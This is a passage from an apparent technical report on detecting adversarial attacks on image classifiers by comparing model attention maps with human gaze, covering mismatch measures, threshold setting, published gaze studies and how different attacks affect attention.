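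Vision transformers have another defect that would disturb a gaze check. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that the networks reuse some tokens from uninformative background areas for internal computations. These tokens take on very large values and leave artefacts in the attention maps. People have no reason to look at an empty stretch of water, so a detector would count artefacts there as a mismatch even on a clean photograph. Darcet and colleagues removed the artefacts by adding tokens, called registers, for these computations. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create the large values.

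Researchers have argued over whether attention explains a language model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different attention weights could yield the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on how explanation is defined, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. A gaze check requires explanation in a narrow sense, in that the label must depend on the highlighted region, but attention weights alone do not establish this dependence.

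Chefer and colleagues offer a class-specific alternative that passes relevance backwards from the chosen class through every layer, combining it with gradients and keeping only positive contributions. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes an image with two dogs in which rollout and Grad-CAM often highlight both when the network has predicted only one, while this method isolates the predicted dog.

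### Measures of mismatch

A formula reduces the difference between the human map and the model map to one number, the gaze deviation score. H(p) and M(p) are the values of the human and model maps at position p, and each map's values sum to 1.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the human map is

KL(H‖M) = Σₚ H(p) · ln(H(p) / M(p))

The divergence is zero when the maps are identical and has no upper limit. The formula weights each place by H(p), so it penalises a model map heavily for leaving out what people look at and only mildly for including other things. If people look only at the bird and the model map is divided equally between the bird and the water, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If people divide their gaze equally between the bird and the water and the model map covers only the bird, the divergence is infinite.

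Pearson correlation treats both kinds of error alike:

r = Σₚ (H(p) − H̄)(M(p) − M̄) / √(Σₚ (H(p) − H̄)² · Σₚ (M(p) − M̄)²)

H̄ and M̄ are the averages of the maps. The correlation r ranges from 1 for a perfect linear match to −1 for opposite maps, so a detector would use 1 − r as its score. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, which makes it insensitive to how strongly a map emphasises its peaks. The earlier lower bound on the gaze deviation score holds for √(1 − r), which obeys the triangle inequality, but not for KL.

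The area under the curve (AUC) uses the individual fixations instead of a smoothed human map. It is the chance that the model map has a higher value at a fixated place f than at another place u, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(M(f) > M(u)) + ½ P(M(f) = M(u))

A perfect map scores 1 and a random map scores 0.5. Researchers use the same statistic, usually called AUROC, to evaluate whole detectors, but they compare attacked images with clean ones instead of comparing places within an image.

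The measures can score the same map very differently. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) showed this in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, using 300 photographs with gaze from 39 people. When they set a random quarter of the above-average pixels in the human maps to zero, KL rose from 0 to 2.55, which is worse than the 2.09 of a uniform map. Pearson correlation only fell from 1 to 0.85.

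This sensitivity is a problem for Grad-CAM, whose formula sets part of the map to exactly zero. Software avoids dividing by zero by adding a tiny constant, and the size of that constant determines how much each zero raises the KL score. A builder who uses KL should add a small uniform background to every model map and keep its size the same for all images.

### A four-region example

Suppose we divide the flamingo photograph into four regions: the bird, the water, the sky and the far bank. The human map weights them (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10). The model map of the clean photograph is (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), and an attack changes it to (0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10), which puts most of the weight on the water.

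For the clean photograph,

KL = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.55) + 3 × 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) ≈ 0.169 − 0.122 ≈ 0.05 nats

For the attacked one, the sky and the bank contribute nothing because the two maps agree there:

KL = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.20) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.60) ≈ 0.877 − 0.179 ≈ 0.70 nats

The whole increase comes from the weight the bird has lost. The water, where the attack moved the map, slightly lowers the sum.

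The table adds a milder attack that leaves the bird as the strongest region. For the AUC column, all fixations are on the bird.

| Model map | KL (nats) | Pearson | Spearman | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attacked (0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.70 | −0.14 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Mildly attacked (0.45, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

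Pearson correlation is 1 for the clean photograph, even though the maps differ, because the model map is a flatter version of the human one. AUC doesn't detect the mild attack at all because it depends only on the order of the values, and the bird still ranks first.

### Correcting for the centre

People tend to look at the middle of a picture, so a model map that is strong there gets a higher score unless the score corrects for this bias. In the data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a blob in the centre predicted fixations with an AUC of 0.78, almost as well as one person's gaze predicted everyone else's (0.80). An attack that moved the model's attention to the middle could therefore look harmless.

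The correction needs a map C, the average of human maps over many other images. For correlation, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues subtract the model map's similarity to this average:

corrected r = r(H, M) − r(C, M)

For KL, a builder can subtract KL(H‖C) from KL(H‖M), so that a model map identical to the average map C always scores zero. For AUC, the usual method takes the comparison locations u from fixations on other images. The central blob's score then drops to 0.51, while one person's gaze still scores 0.64.

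The correction works poorly when the object is in the middle of the image. If everyone looks at a flamingo in the centre, the fixated places and the comparison places coincide, and even an accurate model map scores close to chance. Since photographers tend to centre their subjects, a builder would do well to test the corrected and uncorrected scores on clean images before choosing between them.

### Setting the threshold

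A gaze deviation score means nothing until the builder knows what clean images score. The procedure is simple:

1. Collect clean images of the kind the system will receive, including some that the classifier gets wrong. Obtain human maps the same way as in use, whether from live gaze or from a prediction model.
2. Compute the score for each image, with the map drawn for the predicted class.
3. Choose a tolerable false positive rate and set the threshold so that this share of the clean images exceeds it.

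With 1,000 clean images and a tolerable false positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold lies just below the tenth-highest score. If the threshold were 0.40 nats, the detector would flag the attacked flamingo at 0.70 and accept the mildly attacked one at 0.18. The estimate is rough because it rests on ten images, and the actual false positive rate could easily be from about 0.5 to 1.7 percent. At the intended rate, a filter that handles 10,000 clean images a day would raise about 100 false alarms.

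A single threshold for all classes may cause more false alarms for some classes than for others. If a classifier recognises wading birds partly by the water, clean pictures of flamingos will have higher mismatch scores than clean pictures of cups, and most false alarms will be on pictures of birds. A separate threshold for each predicted class would fix this but requires far more data. Even the ClickMe maps would cover only about 196 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes if they were evenly spread, so a threshold that flags 1 percent of clean images would depend on about two photographs per class. Pooling similar classes, such as all wading birds, would give a steadier estimate.

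The threshold also applies only to the network, mapping method and measure used to set it. Changing any of them changes the clean scores, so the builder has to repeat the procedure.

### How far to trust the maps

Mapping methods disagree even when nobody has attacked the image. Muddamsetty and colleagues compared the gaze they had recorded on 100 ImageNet photographs with three maps of what the classifier relied on:

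| Method | KL (lower is closer) | Spearman (higher is closer) | AUC (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8.44 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.79 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| SIDU | 4.30 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Grad-CAM is closer to human gaze than RISE on two measures but further away on KL, possibly because Grad-CAM's maps contain zeros. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) reports similar inconsistencies between measures in rankings of gaze prediction models. Converting each model's output to suit the measure reduced the disagreement but did not remove it.

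SIDU's better scores do not make it the best choice for a detector. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a map's likeness to human judgement cannot show whether the map is correct, because the network may rely on the background. SIDU's developers designed it to cover the whole object. A method that covers the object regardless of what the network used would match gaze very well on clean images, but it would also hide an attack, because its map would still match gaze.

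A second difficulty is that networks with similar performance can have different maps. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) took six pretrained networks and trained a small added part of each to predict how authentic people had judged AI-generated images to be. They repeated the training ten times per network, with different random starts and training images. Two of the networks, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, predicted the ratings about equally well, at 0.62 and 0.63. Grad-CAM maps from the same network correlated at 0.78 to 0.99 on average, but correlations between different networks were moderate. With a masking method, the correlations between networks were near zero except for one pair of closely related networks.

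These networks predicted ratings instead of naming objects, and most of each network stayed fixed between training runs, which must have helped the maps agree. The maps may also be correct even where they differ. Two of the six networks followed image quality and almost nothing specific to authenticity, so they probably did rely on different evidence. In that case, the gaze check could still work with a separate threshold for each network. But the same networks' maps agreed moderately under Grad-CAM and hardly at all under masking, so at least part of the result depends on the tool. Re Depaolini and Hasson mention one likely reason, which is that Grad-CAM's maps are much smoother.

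### What a builder can check

A map can be tested without a human reference. In the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, software removes pixels in order of importance on the map and records the probability of the predicted class. If the map is right, the probability drops quickly. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, and the probability should rise quickly.

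Muddamsetty and colleagues ran both tests on two kinds of image. On ImageNet photographs, with a standard network called ResNet-50, SIDU did best on the deletion test, with the lowest area under the curve (0.134, against 0.135 for RISE and 0.154 for Grad-CAM). On retinal scans, Grad-CAM did best (0.431, against 0.478 for SIDU and 0.596 for RISE). A builder should therefore run the tests on the system's own images before choosing a method.

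How pixels are removed also affects the result. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region on a plain background can make a network classify the image as a balloon, so they start the insertion test from a blurred image. For deletion, they fill the removed areas with a constant colour, because a good network can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings.

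The same test can be run on a single suspicious image. If the map for "nematode" highlights a patch of water, hiding that patch should lower the score for "nematode". The software should also hide random regions of the same size for comparison, because a mask removes the perturbation along with the picture beneath it. The score for an attacked label might therefore fall sharply wherever the mask is placed, and the drop would not show whether the map is accurate.

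Using several mapping methods gives some protection against the faults of any one of them. If two methods each have a false positive rate of 1 percent, flagging an image only when both scores exceed their thresholds keeps the combined rate at or below 1 percent, but misses attacks that only one method detects. Flagging an image when either score exceeds its threshold catches more attacks, but the false positive rate can reach 2 percent. Running Grad-CAM on every image and using the slower masking methods only when its score is near the threshold would limit computing time.

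## Whether attacks move the model's attention away from human gaze

The closest measurement of whether attacks move a classifier's attention away from human gaze comes from Aalborg University. Researchers there compared recorded gaze with attention maps before and after an attack. Two analyses, apparently of the same recordings, disagree. If individual images vary by a plausible amount, one analysis implies that a detector would be barely better than guessing, and the other implies that it would be fairly good.

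### The two Aalborg analyses

The 100 photographs that Muddamsetty and colleagues used came from ten ImageNet classes. Their five viewers saw each one for three seconds and had to say what kind of object it showed. The team then attacked the ResNet-50 classifier with the fast gradient sign method at three noise levels, and compared the model attention maps of the attacked photographs with the human maps. The average Spearman correlations were:

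| Method | Clean | ε = 0.007 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.271 | 0.253 | 0.223 | 0.211 |
| RISE | 0.197 | 0.212 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| SIDU | 0.331 | 0.331 | 0.293 | 0.282 |

The paper's own table prints the middle noise level as 0.5, but its text gives 0.05.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps move steadily but slowly away from human gaze as the noise increases. At the lowest noise level, their correlation with gaze, already weak on clean photographs, falls by 0.018. SIDU's correlation barely changes at that level and falls by about 0.05 at the highest. RISE's correlation is slightly higher than on clean photographs at all three levels. The RISE results do not support the paper's conclusion that all three methods get worse on every measure as the noise increases. Neither does SIDU's KL divergence from gaze, which is slightly lower at the highest noise level (4.22) than on clean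 photographs (4.30).

The attack changed the maps. At ε = 0.1, the Grad-CAM maps of a photograph before and after the attack had an average correlation of only 0.41. The average was 0.65 for SIDU and 0.24 for RISE. However, RISE uses random masks, so its maps would also differ somewhat between two runs on the same clean photograph, and the paper does not report by how much.

The attack moved Grad-CAM's map a long way, but not much further from where people looked, because the map barely agreed with human gaze to begin with. With √(1 − r) as the distance, the attack moved the map by about √(1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.77, while the distance between the map and gaze on clean photographs was already √(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.85. Since the movement is smaller than the ordinary disagreement, the lower bound on the gaze deviation score does not guarantee any deviation from gaze. The actual distance from gaze rose from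 about 0.85 to 0.89. These figures are only approximate because they come from averages.

The measures may also understate how far attention moves. In *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019) found a gap between human gaze and network attention in three vision tasks. They warn that rank correlation is sensitive to people's habit of looking at the centre of an image, and the Aalborg analyses describe no correction for this.

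Two of the five people who wrote the Aalborg paper report a much larger effect elsewhere. Fenoy and Ciontos, in *Performance evaluation of Explainable AI methods against adversarial noise*, describe the same set-up, with 100 images from ten classes, five viewers, three seconds per image and the same three noise levels. They tested only Grad-CAM and SIDU:

| Method | Clean | ε = 0.007 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
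|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.16 |
| SIDU | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

In this analysis, Grad-CAM's maps of the attacked images tended to be strongest where people looked least. They were also almost uncorrelated with its maps of the clean images (−0.04 to −0.10). SIDU's maps, however, moved closer to human gaze at the two lower noise levels.

### What could explain the gap

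Fenoy and Ciontos suspect that Grad-CAM degrades under attack because it relies on gradients, which the attack exploits, whereas SIDU does not use them. That may partly explain why the two methods differ, but it cannot explain why Grad-CAM deteriorated sharply in one analysis and barely changed in the other.

A different classifier could explain it. Fenoy and Ciontos do not name the one they used, and networks differ both in where their attention lies and in how easily an attack moves it.

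The two analyses must also have processed the maps differently. On clean images, the KL divergence between Grad-CAM and gaze is 0.81 in one and 9.79 in the other, although both seem to use the same photographs. This twelvefold difference suggests that they used different smoothing, different scaling or a different constant in place of zeros. Smoothing and scaling could also affect the correlations.

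The pattern of the results is also odd. Nearly all of Grad-CAM's drop occurs at the lowest noise level, and making the noise 14 times stronger adds very little. But the attack sometimes fails at that level. In one of Fenoy and Ciontos's examples, a photograph of a Model T, an early Ford car, keeps its correct label at ε = 0.007 and becomes a "tricycle" only at 0.05. One would expect the map of such an image to change little. This pattern might mean that the software handled clean and attacked images differently in some way besides the added noise, but this is a guess that only the code could confirm.

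The smaller shift seems more credible, because Muddamsetty and colleagues name their network, and their Grad-CAM results change gradually with the noise. But both analyses use the same small group of viewers, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement independently.

Neither analysis reports how many photographs changed label, and the averages probably include failed attacks. Excluding those attacks would increase the average shifts, but the smaller one would still not be large. If a third of the photographs kept the same label and attention map at ε = 0.007, the average loss on the others would be 0.027 instead of 0.018.

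### What the shifts would mean for a detector

Both analyses report averages but not detection rates, false positive rates or the spread of scores from image to image. Without the spread, it is hard to tell from an average shift how well attacks could be detected. A shift of 0.018 would be easy to detect if every clean photograph had almost the same correlation with gaze, and nearly impossible to detect if the correlations varied widely.

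A rough estimate is possible if we assume a spread. Suppose that the correlations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.15, the same for clean and attacked photographs. The 0.15 is an assumption, not a measurement. If we pick one clean and one attacked photograph at random, the difference between their correlations has a mean of Δ, the average shift, and a standard deviation of σ√2. A detector that flags low correlations ranks the pair correctly when this difference is positive, so

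AUROC = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For the shift that Muddamsetty and colleagues found in Grad-CAM at ε = 0.007, this gives Φ(0.018 / 0.212) ≈ 0.53, close to the 0.5 of guessing. For the shift that Fenoy and Ciontos found at the same level, it gives Φ(0.31 / 0.212) ≈ 0.93.

The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumed spread. The middle row is the shift in the larger paper at its highest noise level.

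| Average loss of correlation | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.060 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The smaller shifts do not make a useful detector at any spread in this range. The same calculation for RISE at ε = 0.007 gives 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because its attacked maps were closer to human gaze than its clean maps.

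The detector would do worse at the strict thresholds that a working system needs. With σ = 0.15 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would catch about 1.4 percent of attacks at a shift of 0.018, about 2.7 percent at 0.060, and only about 40 percent even at 0.31. Flagging images at random would catch 1 percent.

A mean loss of 0.018 could also come from a few large effects, for example if six photographs in 100 lost 0.30 each and the rest lost nothing. The detector would then catch some of the six, but at a false positive rate of 1 percent it would still catch only about three attacks in 100 in total. The shift at ε = 0.007 may also be mostly chance. With a spread of 0.15, the averages of two independent sets of 100 photographs would typically differ by about 0.02. Using the same photographs in both conditions should reduce this error, but the paper gives no statistical test. The Aalborg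 researchers could settle most of these questions by publishing the scores of the 100 photographs before and after the attack, because the real AUROC can be calculated directly from them.

### How the result depends on the attack

Both Aalborg analyses used the fast gradient sign method. Other attacks affect the map differently.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compared Grad-CAM maps before and after four attacks. It tested two ResNet classifiers and the vision transformer Swin-T on ImageNet and two collections of very small images. For each pair of maps, it measured the pixel-by-pixel difference and the similarity of the overall pattern. The study had no human data, so its results show how far the model's attention moved but not whether it moved away from human gaze.

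One of the attacks, DeepFool, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's predicted class. It changed the label of every image the team tested, yet the attention maps before and after were very similar on all the datasets and networks, though many individual images showed clear differences. The team concludes that attacks tend to shift attention only slightly and to nearby places, but can sometimes move it across the image.

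Grad-CAM's formula may explain why DeepFool changes the attention map so little. The map is a weighted sum of feature maps, and a very small perturbation probably changes most of the feature maps only slightly. The weights change because they now belong to a different class. But the nearest class is often a similar one, and the network is likely to recognise a flamingo and an egret by many of the same features. Both maps will then highlight the bird. An attacker could therefore evade the gaze check much of the time by using DeepFool, even without knowing about the check.

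Lorenz and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example requires the model's attention maps for the clean and attacked images to differ. Almost any change to the pixels will satisfy this condition, even if the difference in attention is too small for a gaze check to detect.

Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, compared two more attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Pixel Attack changes a few pixels by a large amount, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes repeated small gradient steps that change many pixels slightly. Under Pixel Attack, the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class moved either towards the changed pixels or away from them. Under PGD, it stayed in the same region. They judged this by eye from example images and reported no numbers, so the evidence is only suggestive.

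They also drew the maps for other classes. After PGD, the map for the correct class was badly distorted, and the map for the false class came to resemble the correct class's map on the clean image. If an attack made the model classify a flamingo as a nematode in this way, the nematode map would lie on the bird and agree with human gaze.

The distorted attention map for the correct class would reveal the attack, but only an operator looking at the picture knows which class is correct. The system then doesn't need an eye tracker, because the operator's label, "flamingo", already differs from the classifier's, "nematode".

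Kotyan and Vargas also used a simpler saliency map, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Under PGD, this map became more diffuse around the object, although the Grad-CAM map for the predicted class did not move. A detector based on pixel sensitivity might therefore catch attacks that one based on Grad-CAM would miss. However, pixel-sensitivity maps are already scattered on many clean images, and nobody appears to have compared the diffuse maps seen under attack with human gaze.

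### Visible patches and added objects

Some attackers alter only one small region of a picture, as strongly as they like, without trying to hide the change. One attack that Lorenz and colleagues tested confines PGD to a square of 60 by 60 pixels, about 7 percent of a 224 by 224 picture, with no limit on how much the pixel values may change. It changed ResNet-50's label on 98 percent of ImageNet photographs.

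Like the small border patches in Zhou and Firestone's photographs, this kind of patch may draw people's gaze as well as the model's attention, which could make it harder to detect with a gaze check. Lai and colleagues distinguish attention directed by a goal from attention captured by a striking stimulus, such as one whose colour stands out from the background. A person who has to name the bird has a reason to look at it, but a square of garish noise may still attract a few fixations.

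Those fixations would lower the score. Suppose a model map puts 80 percent of its weight on the patch and 20 percent on the bird. If people give the patch 10 percent of their gaze, the KL divergence is 0.90 ln(0.90/0.20) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.80) ≈ 1.15 nats. If they give it half of their gaze, the divergence falls to about 0.22 nats. With the threshold of 0.40 nats from the earlier example, the detector would catch the attack in the first case and miss it in the second.

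Laboratory tests that reuse gaze recorded on the clean photograph will overestimate how well attacks are detected. A live operator who notices an adversarial patch can simply report it, so comparing the model's attention with human gaze would be more useful where nobody is watching and a gaze prediction model estimates where a person would look.

A newer kind of attack hides the evidence for the attacker's chosen class in an object that looks as though it belongs in the scene. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) use an image generator to add a less prominent second object, the "carrier", to the background. They steer the generator until ResNet-50 outputs the class they chose. The carrier may belong to that class, share some of its features or only loosely resemble it. The changes are not small, but the main subject stays recognisable.

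The method works partly because the software divides the gradient by its overall size, which fixes the total strength of each step. A strong gradient on the carrier therefore leaves less of the change for the subject. If the carrier's gradient is as large as the subject's and the rest of the picture contributes nothing, the subject receives 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of the change it would otherwise receive.

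Jiang and colleagues asked three people per image to choose the primary subject from four labels, one of which was the attacker's target. The majority chose the intended subject in 5,398 of 5,400 images. To test how much the false label depended on the carrier, the team painted the carrier white in 1,130 successfully attacked images, and 597 of them (52.8 percent) lost the attacker's label.

This is probably the most favourable case for a gaze check. People see one object as the subject, but in about half of the images the classifier needs a different object to keep its answer. However, the study did not record gaze. Someone can glance at a ping-pong ball in the background and still say that the picture shows a dog, and those glances would lower the mismatch, as they do for a patch. In the other 47 percent of the images, the classifier kept the false label without the carrier, so enough of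 the evidence for that label lay elsewhere, possibly on the subject itself. When the carrier actually belongs to the target class, the classifier has named something in the picture, which also happens in ordinary photographs with two objects.

### Attacks that change what people see

In the cases so far, a person still sees the same thing in the picture, but the classifier's label changes. In an invariance-based attack, the attacker instead changes the picture so that a person should give a different answer, but the classifier keeps its old one.

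Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples*, used human gaze data to develop two invariance-based attacks. One covers parts of the picture, and the other inserts a patch from a second picture. They recorded the eye movements of 25 people and tested how well machines, and people given limited time, could classify partly covered pictures. They conclude that such attacks are possible even on complex images but require care.

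If people identify a flamingo by its neck and beak, a map of their fixations shows this attacker what to hide. A classifier that relies partly on the water may still label the image "flamingo" after a person can no longer recognize the bird.

A gaze check could in principle detect these pictures because they still contain things to look at, unlike Borji's images, in which the objects dissolve into noise. Viewers would probably look at the inserted patch or at whatever remains visible, while the classifier's map would stay on the water. The mismatch could be large if the human map comes from the altered picture. No published study appears to have calculated gaze deviation scores for invariance-based attacks, so it is unknown whether they would stand out from clean pictures.

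### Newer and more accurate networks

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and nobody appears to have repeated the Aalborg comparison on a current vision model. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) examines whether more human-like vision models are harder to attack, but it measures how closely their internal representations match human ones, not where the models attend.

The broadest evidence on newer networks concerns where in the image perturbations fall. Linsley and colleagues tested 283 networks, mostly convolutional networks and vision transformers, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class. For each network and photograph, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the label, then correlated its strength at each place with the photograph's ClickMe map. They call the average correlation "adversarial alignment". They avoided the fast gradient sign method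 because it changes every pixel equally, leaving no pattern to compare.

Attacks on more accurate networks needed larger perturbations, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and perturbation size. These perturbations also had lower adversarial alignment, meaning they fell less on the features that matter to people. The correlation between accuracy and alignment was −0.53. The most accurate network, at 89.6 percent, had an alignment of −0.15, so its perturbations tended to be stronger where people had marked less. A network with 79.0 percent accuracy had an alignment of 0.38. Attacks on convolutional networks were more aligned than attacks on vision transformers.

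The part of an image that an attacker changes is not necessarily the part the classifier's output then depends on, because a deep network combines information from distant parts of an image. For example, a perturbation in the water around a bird could alter how the network processes the bird. So although attacks on accurate networks more often change parts of the picture that people do not need, the gaze check would not necessarily work better on those networks.

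The other difficulty is that a model's attention can differ from human attention even without an attack. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that the attention of more accurate networks agrees less with ClickMe maps on clean images. If this ordinary disagreement rises along with the effect of the attack, the detector may gain nothing. Linsley and colleagues did not measure either effect on the model's attention maps for attacked images, so their data cannot show which is larger. They also used clicks instead of gaze.

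A defender could try to reduce the ordinary disagreement by training the network on human maps. The method that Linsley and colleagues used for this, the neural harmonizer, adds a term to the loss:

loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖Pᵢ(G) − Pᵢ(H)‖² + classification error + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

G is a map of how sensitive the network's output is to each place in the image, and H is the ClickMe map. Pᵢ shrinks both maps to the i-th of several sizes, so they must match in outline as well as in detail. Before the comparison, the software puts the maps on a common scale and sets negative values to zero. λ₁ sets the weight given to agreement with people, and the last term penalizes large network parameters θ.

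The team trained 14 networks in this way. On clean images, these networks agreed with people 45 to 75 percent as much as people agreed with each other. The best of the 84 networks in the earlier comparison had reached 38 percent, on what appears to be the same scale. Perturbations against the newly trained networks were also significantly more aligned with the ClickMe maps than those against any other network in the study. On a picture of a monkey, for example, the successful perturbation distorted the face and left the rest almost untouched. A ResNet-50 trained this way also withstood larger perturbations, with an average size of 14.7. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 reached 24.0 but was 14 percent less accurate.

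Training a model on human maps could both help and hurt a gaze check. Clean images would have lower gaze deviation scores, so the threshold could be lower. But if attacks change the monkey's face, which is where people look, the model's output may still depend on the face, and the attacked image might also have a low score.

Linsley and colleagues consider attacks of this kind less dangerous because a large change to the features people rely on should be easier to notice and should also mislead people. Their experiments did not test this prediction, since they measured where perturbations fell and not how people respond to the attacked images. If the prediction is right, training on human maps would protect the classifier mainly by forcing attackers to make visible changes, and comparing its attention with gaze would add less than it does for an ordinary network.

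## Telling an attack from an ordinary mistake

A shift in attention helps a detector identify attacks only if clean images rarely cause the same shift. Many do, for example because the photograph is blurred, the object is new to the classifier, or the classifier relies on the background. A classifier can also attend to the right object but mislabel it, in which case the mismatch score stays low.

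An answer can be right or wrong, and the attention behind it can be like or unlike a person's. All four combinations occur without an attack:

1. Right answer, human-like attention. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) compares people's fixations with a network's attention maps on images of text characters. When both had read a character correctly, they had focused on similar regions. A gaze check would accept these images, as it should.

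2. Right answer, unlike attention. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about pictures. It got one right by relying on the surface and lines of a sports court, while people attended to the players. A gaze check would raise a false alarm.

3. Wrong answer, unlike attention. In the character study, the network's attention and people's fixations fell on different regions when the network misread a character. A gaze check could flag the error, but nobody had attacked the image.

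4. Wrong answer, human-like attention. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, show a program playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. It attended to an enemy ghost, as a person would, and then ran into it. A gaze check would miss the error.

Like an ordinary mistake, a successful attack produces a wrong answer with the model's attention either on the object or elsewhere, so the two will look alike. The score could separate them only if the model's attention were further from human gaze in attacks than in ordinary mistakes. No published study appears to have compared the two.

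Models may often make mistakes even when their attention is well placed. *Mind's Eye* (2026) tests models that handle both text and images on multiple-choice visual puzzles. Attention to the correct option correlated only modestly with success (0.34). Even in the quarter of cases where that attention was highest, the models solved 35.7 percent of the puzzles, while people solved more than 80 percent. When the models chose a wrong option, they had attended to it about as much as to the right one.

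### Mistakes in Atari games

Guo and colleagues give the most detailed account of how attention relates to mistakes. They trained networks, called agents, to play six Atari games by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the points it scores. They then compared the agents' attention with that of expert human players.

The human data came from Atari-HEAD, a set of eye-tracking recordings of experts who played almost frame by frame, which gave them enough time to look properly. But the agents play worse than the experts and reach situations the experts never did, so many of their frames have no recorded gaze. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict gaze, using about 80 percent of the recordings. On the rest, its predicted gaze maps had an average correlation of 0.56 with real gaze and an AUC of 0.97.

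To map an agent's attention, the team blurred the frame around one point at a time and measured how much the network's last internal layer changed:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

Here I is the frame, Φ(I, i, j) is the same frame blurred around the point (i, j), and π is the activity of the last layer. Five agents with different random starts had similar maps, with an average correlation of 0.92, so the team averaged the maps.

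During training, the correlation between the agents' attention and predicted human gaze rose from 0.17 to 0.32, and the agents' scores rose with it. Human-like attention is associated with good play on average, but the link is much weaker for individual mistakes.

For each game except Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly, the team compared 100 frames from just before an agent lost a life with 100 ordinary frames. In Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, attention was less human-like before a lost life than in ordinary frames, and the agents often neglected what a person would look at, such as an approaching enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, attention was more human-like before a lost life. In one Seaquest frame, the agent and human attention maps both emphasised the empty oxygen bar, but the agent failed to refill it. Breakout had both kinds of mistake. In one frame the agent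 ignored the ball, and in another it attended to a ball it could still have saved but missed it.

Guo and colleagues call a mistake "bad perception" when the agent's attention drifts away from the human map before a failure, which means it has not found the relevant objects. If its attention stays close to the map, the agent has found the objects but made the wrong move, which they call "bad policy". An image classifier makes the equivalent of a bad-policy mistake when it relies on the bird but gives it the wrong label.

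A gaze check that flags high deviation would therefore have helped somewhat to predict mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge. In Ms. Pac-Man it would probably have done worse than guessing, because deviation was lower before a mistake than at other times.

Part of the difference between the games may have other causes. A frame just before a lost life often contains one urgent threat that would attract anyone's attention, so a fairer comparison would use equally dangerous frames that the agent survived. The human maps are also predictions from a model, which was least accurate in Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite (correlations of 0.45 and 0.52 with real gaze) and more accurate in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man (0.55 and 0.67). Some of the apparent drift in the first two games could be the gaze model's error on frames unlike those it learned from. Guo and colleagues add that players keep some objects in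 memory without looking at them, and that saliency maps are better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

Nobody attacked the agents in any of these experiments. The results show that ordinary mistakes can occur with either more or less human-like attention, but not how an attack would change that attention.

### Shortcuts on clean images

A shortcut is a feature that often appears with a class in the training images without being part of it, such as water in photos of wading birds. *Gaze-Guided Learning* (Li, Xue and Su, 2025) describes a vision transformer that had learned to associate people with the labels "bus" and "horse". Its attention fell on passengers and riders, while human gaze moved to the vehicle or the animal.

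The printed examples are all misclassifications. But a network learns a shortcut because the shortcut usually gives the right answer in training, so it should also produce many correct labels. For example, a network may label a picture of a horse and rider "horse" because of the rider. The picture's gaze deviation score would then be high even though the label is correct and the image is clean.

The gaze data comes from Gaze-CIFAR-10, which Li and colleagues built from the 60,000 small images of CIFAR-10. They enlarged each image from 32 to 1,024 pixels a side with a network that fills in plausible detail. Twenty people wearing a headset with an eye tracker first saw two images from different classes, which encourages people to look for differences between the classes. They then viewed one image from those classes for five seconds. Adding this gaze data as an input raised accuracy from 81.2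 to 84.2 percent for the vision transformer and from 71.0 to 81.8 percent for a ResNet-50.

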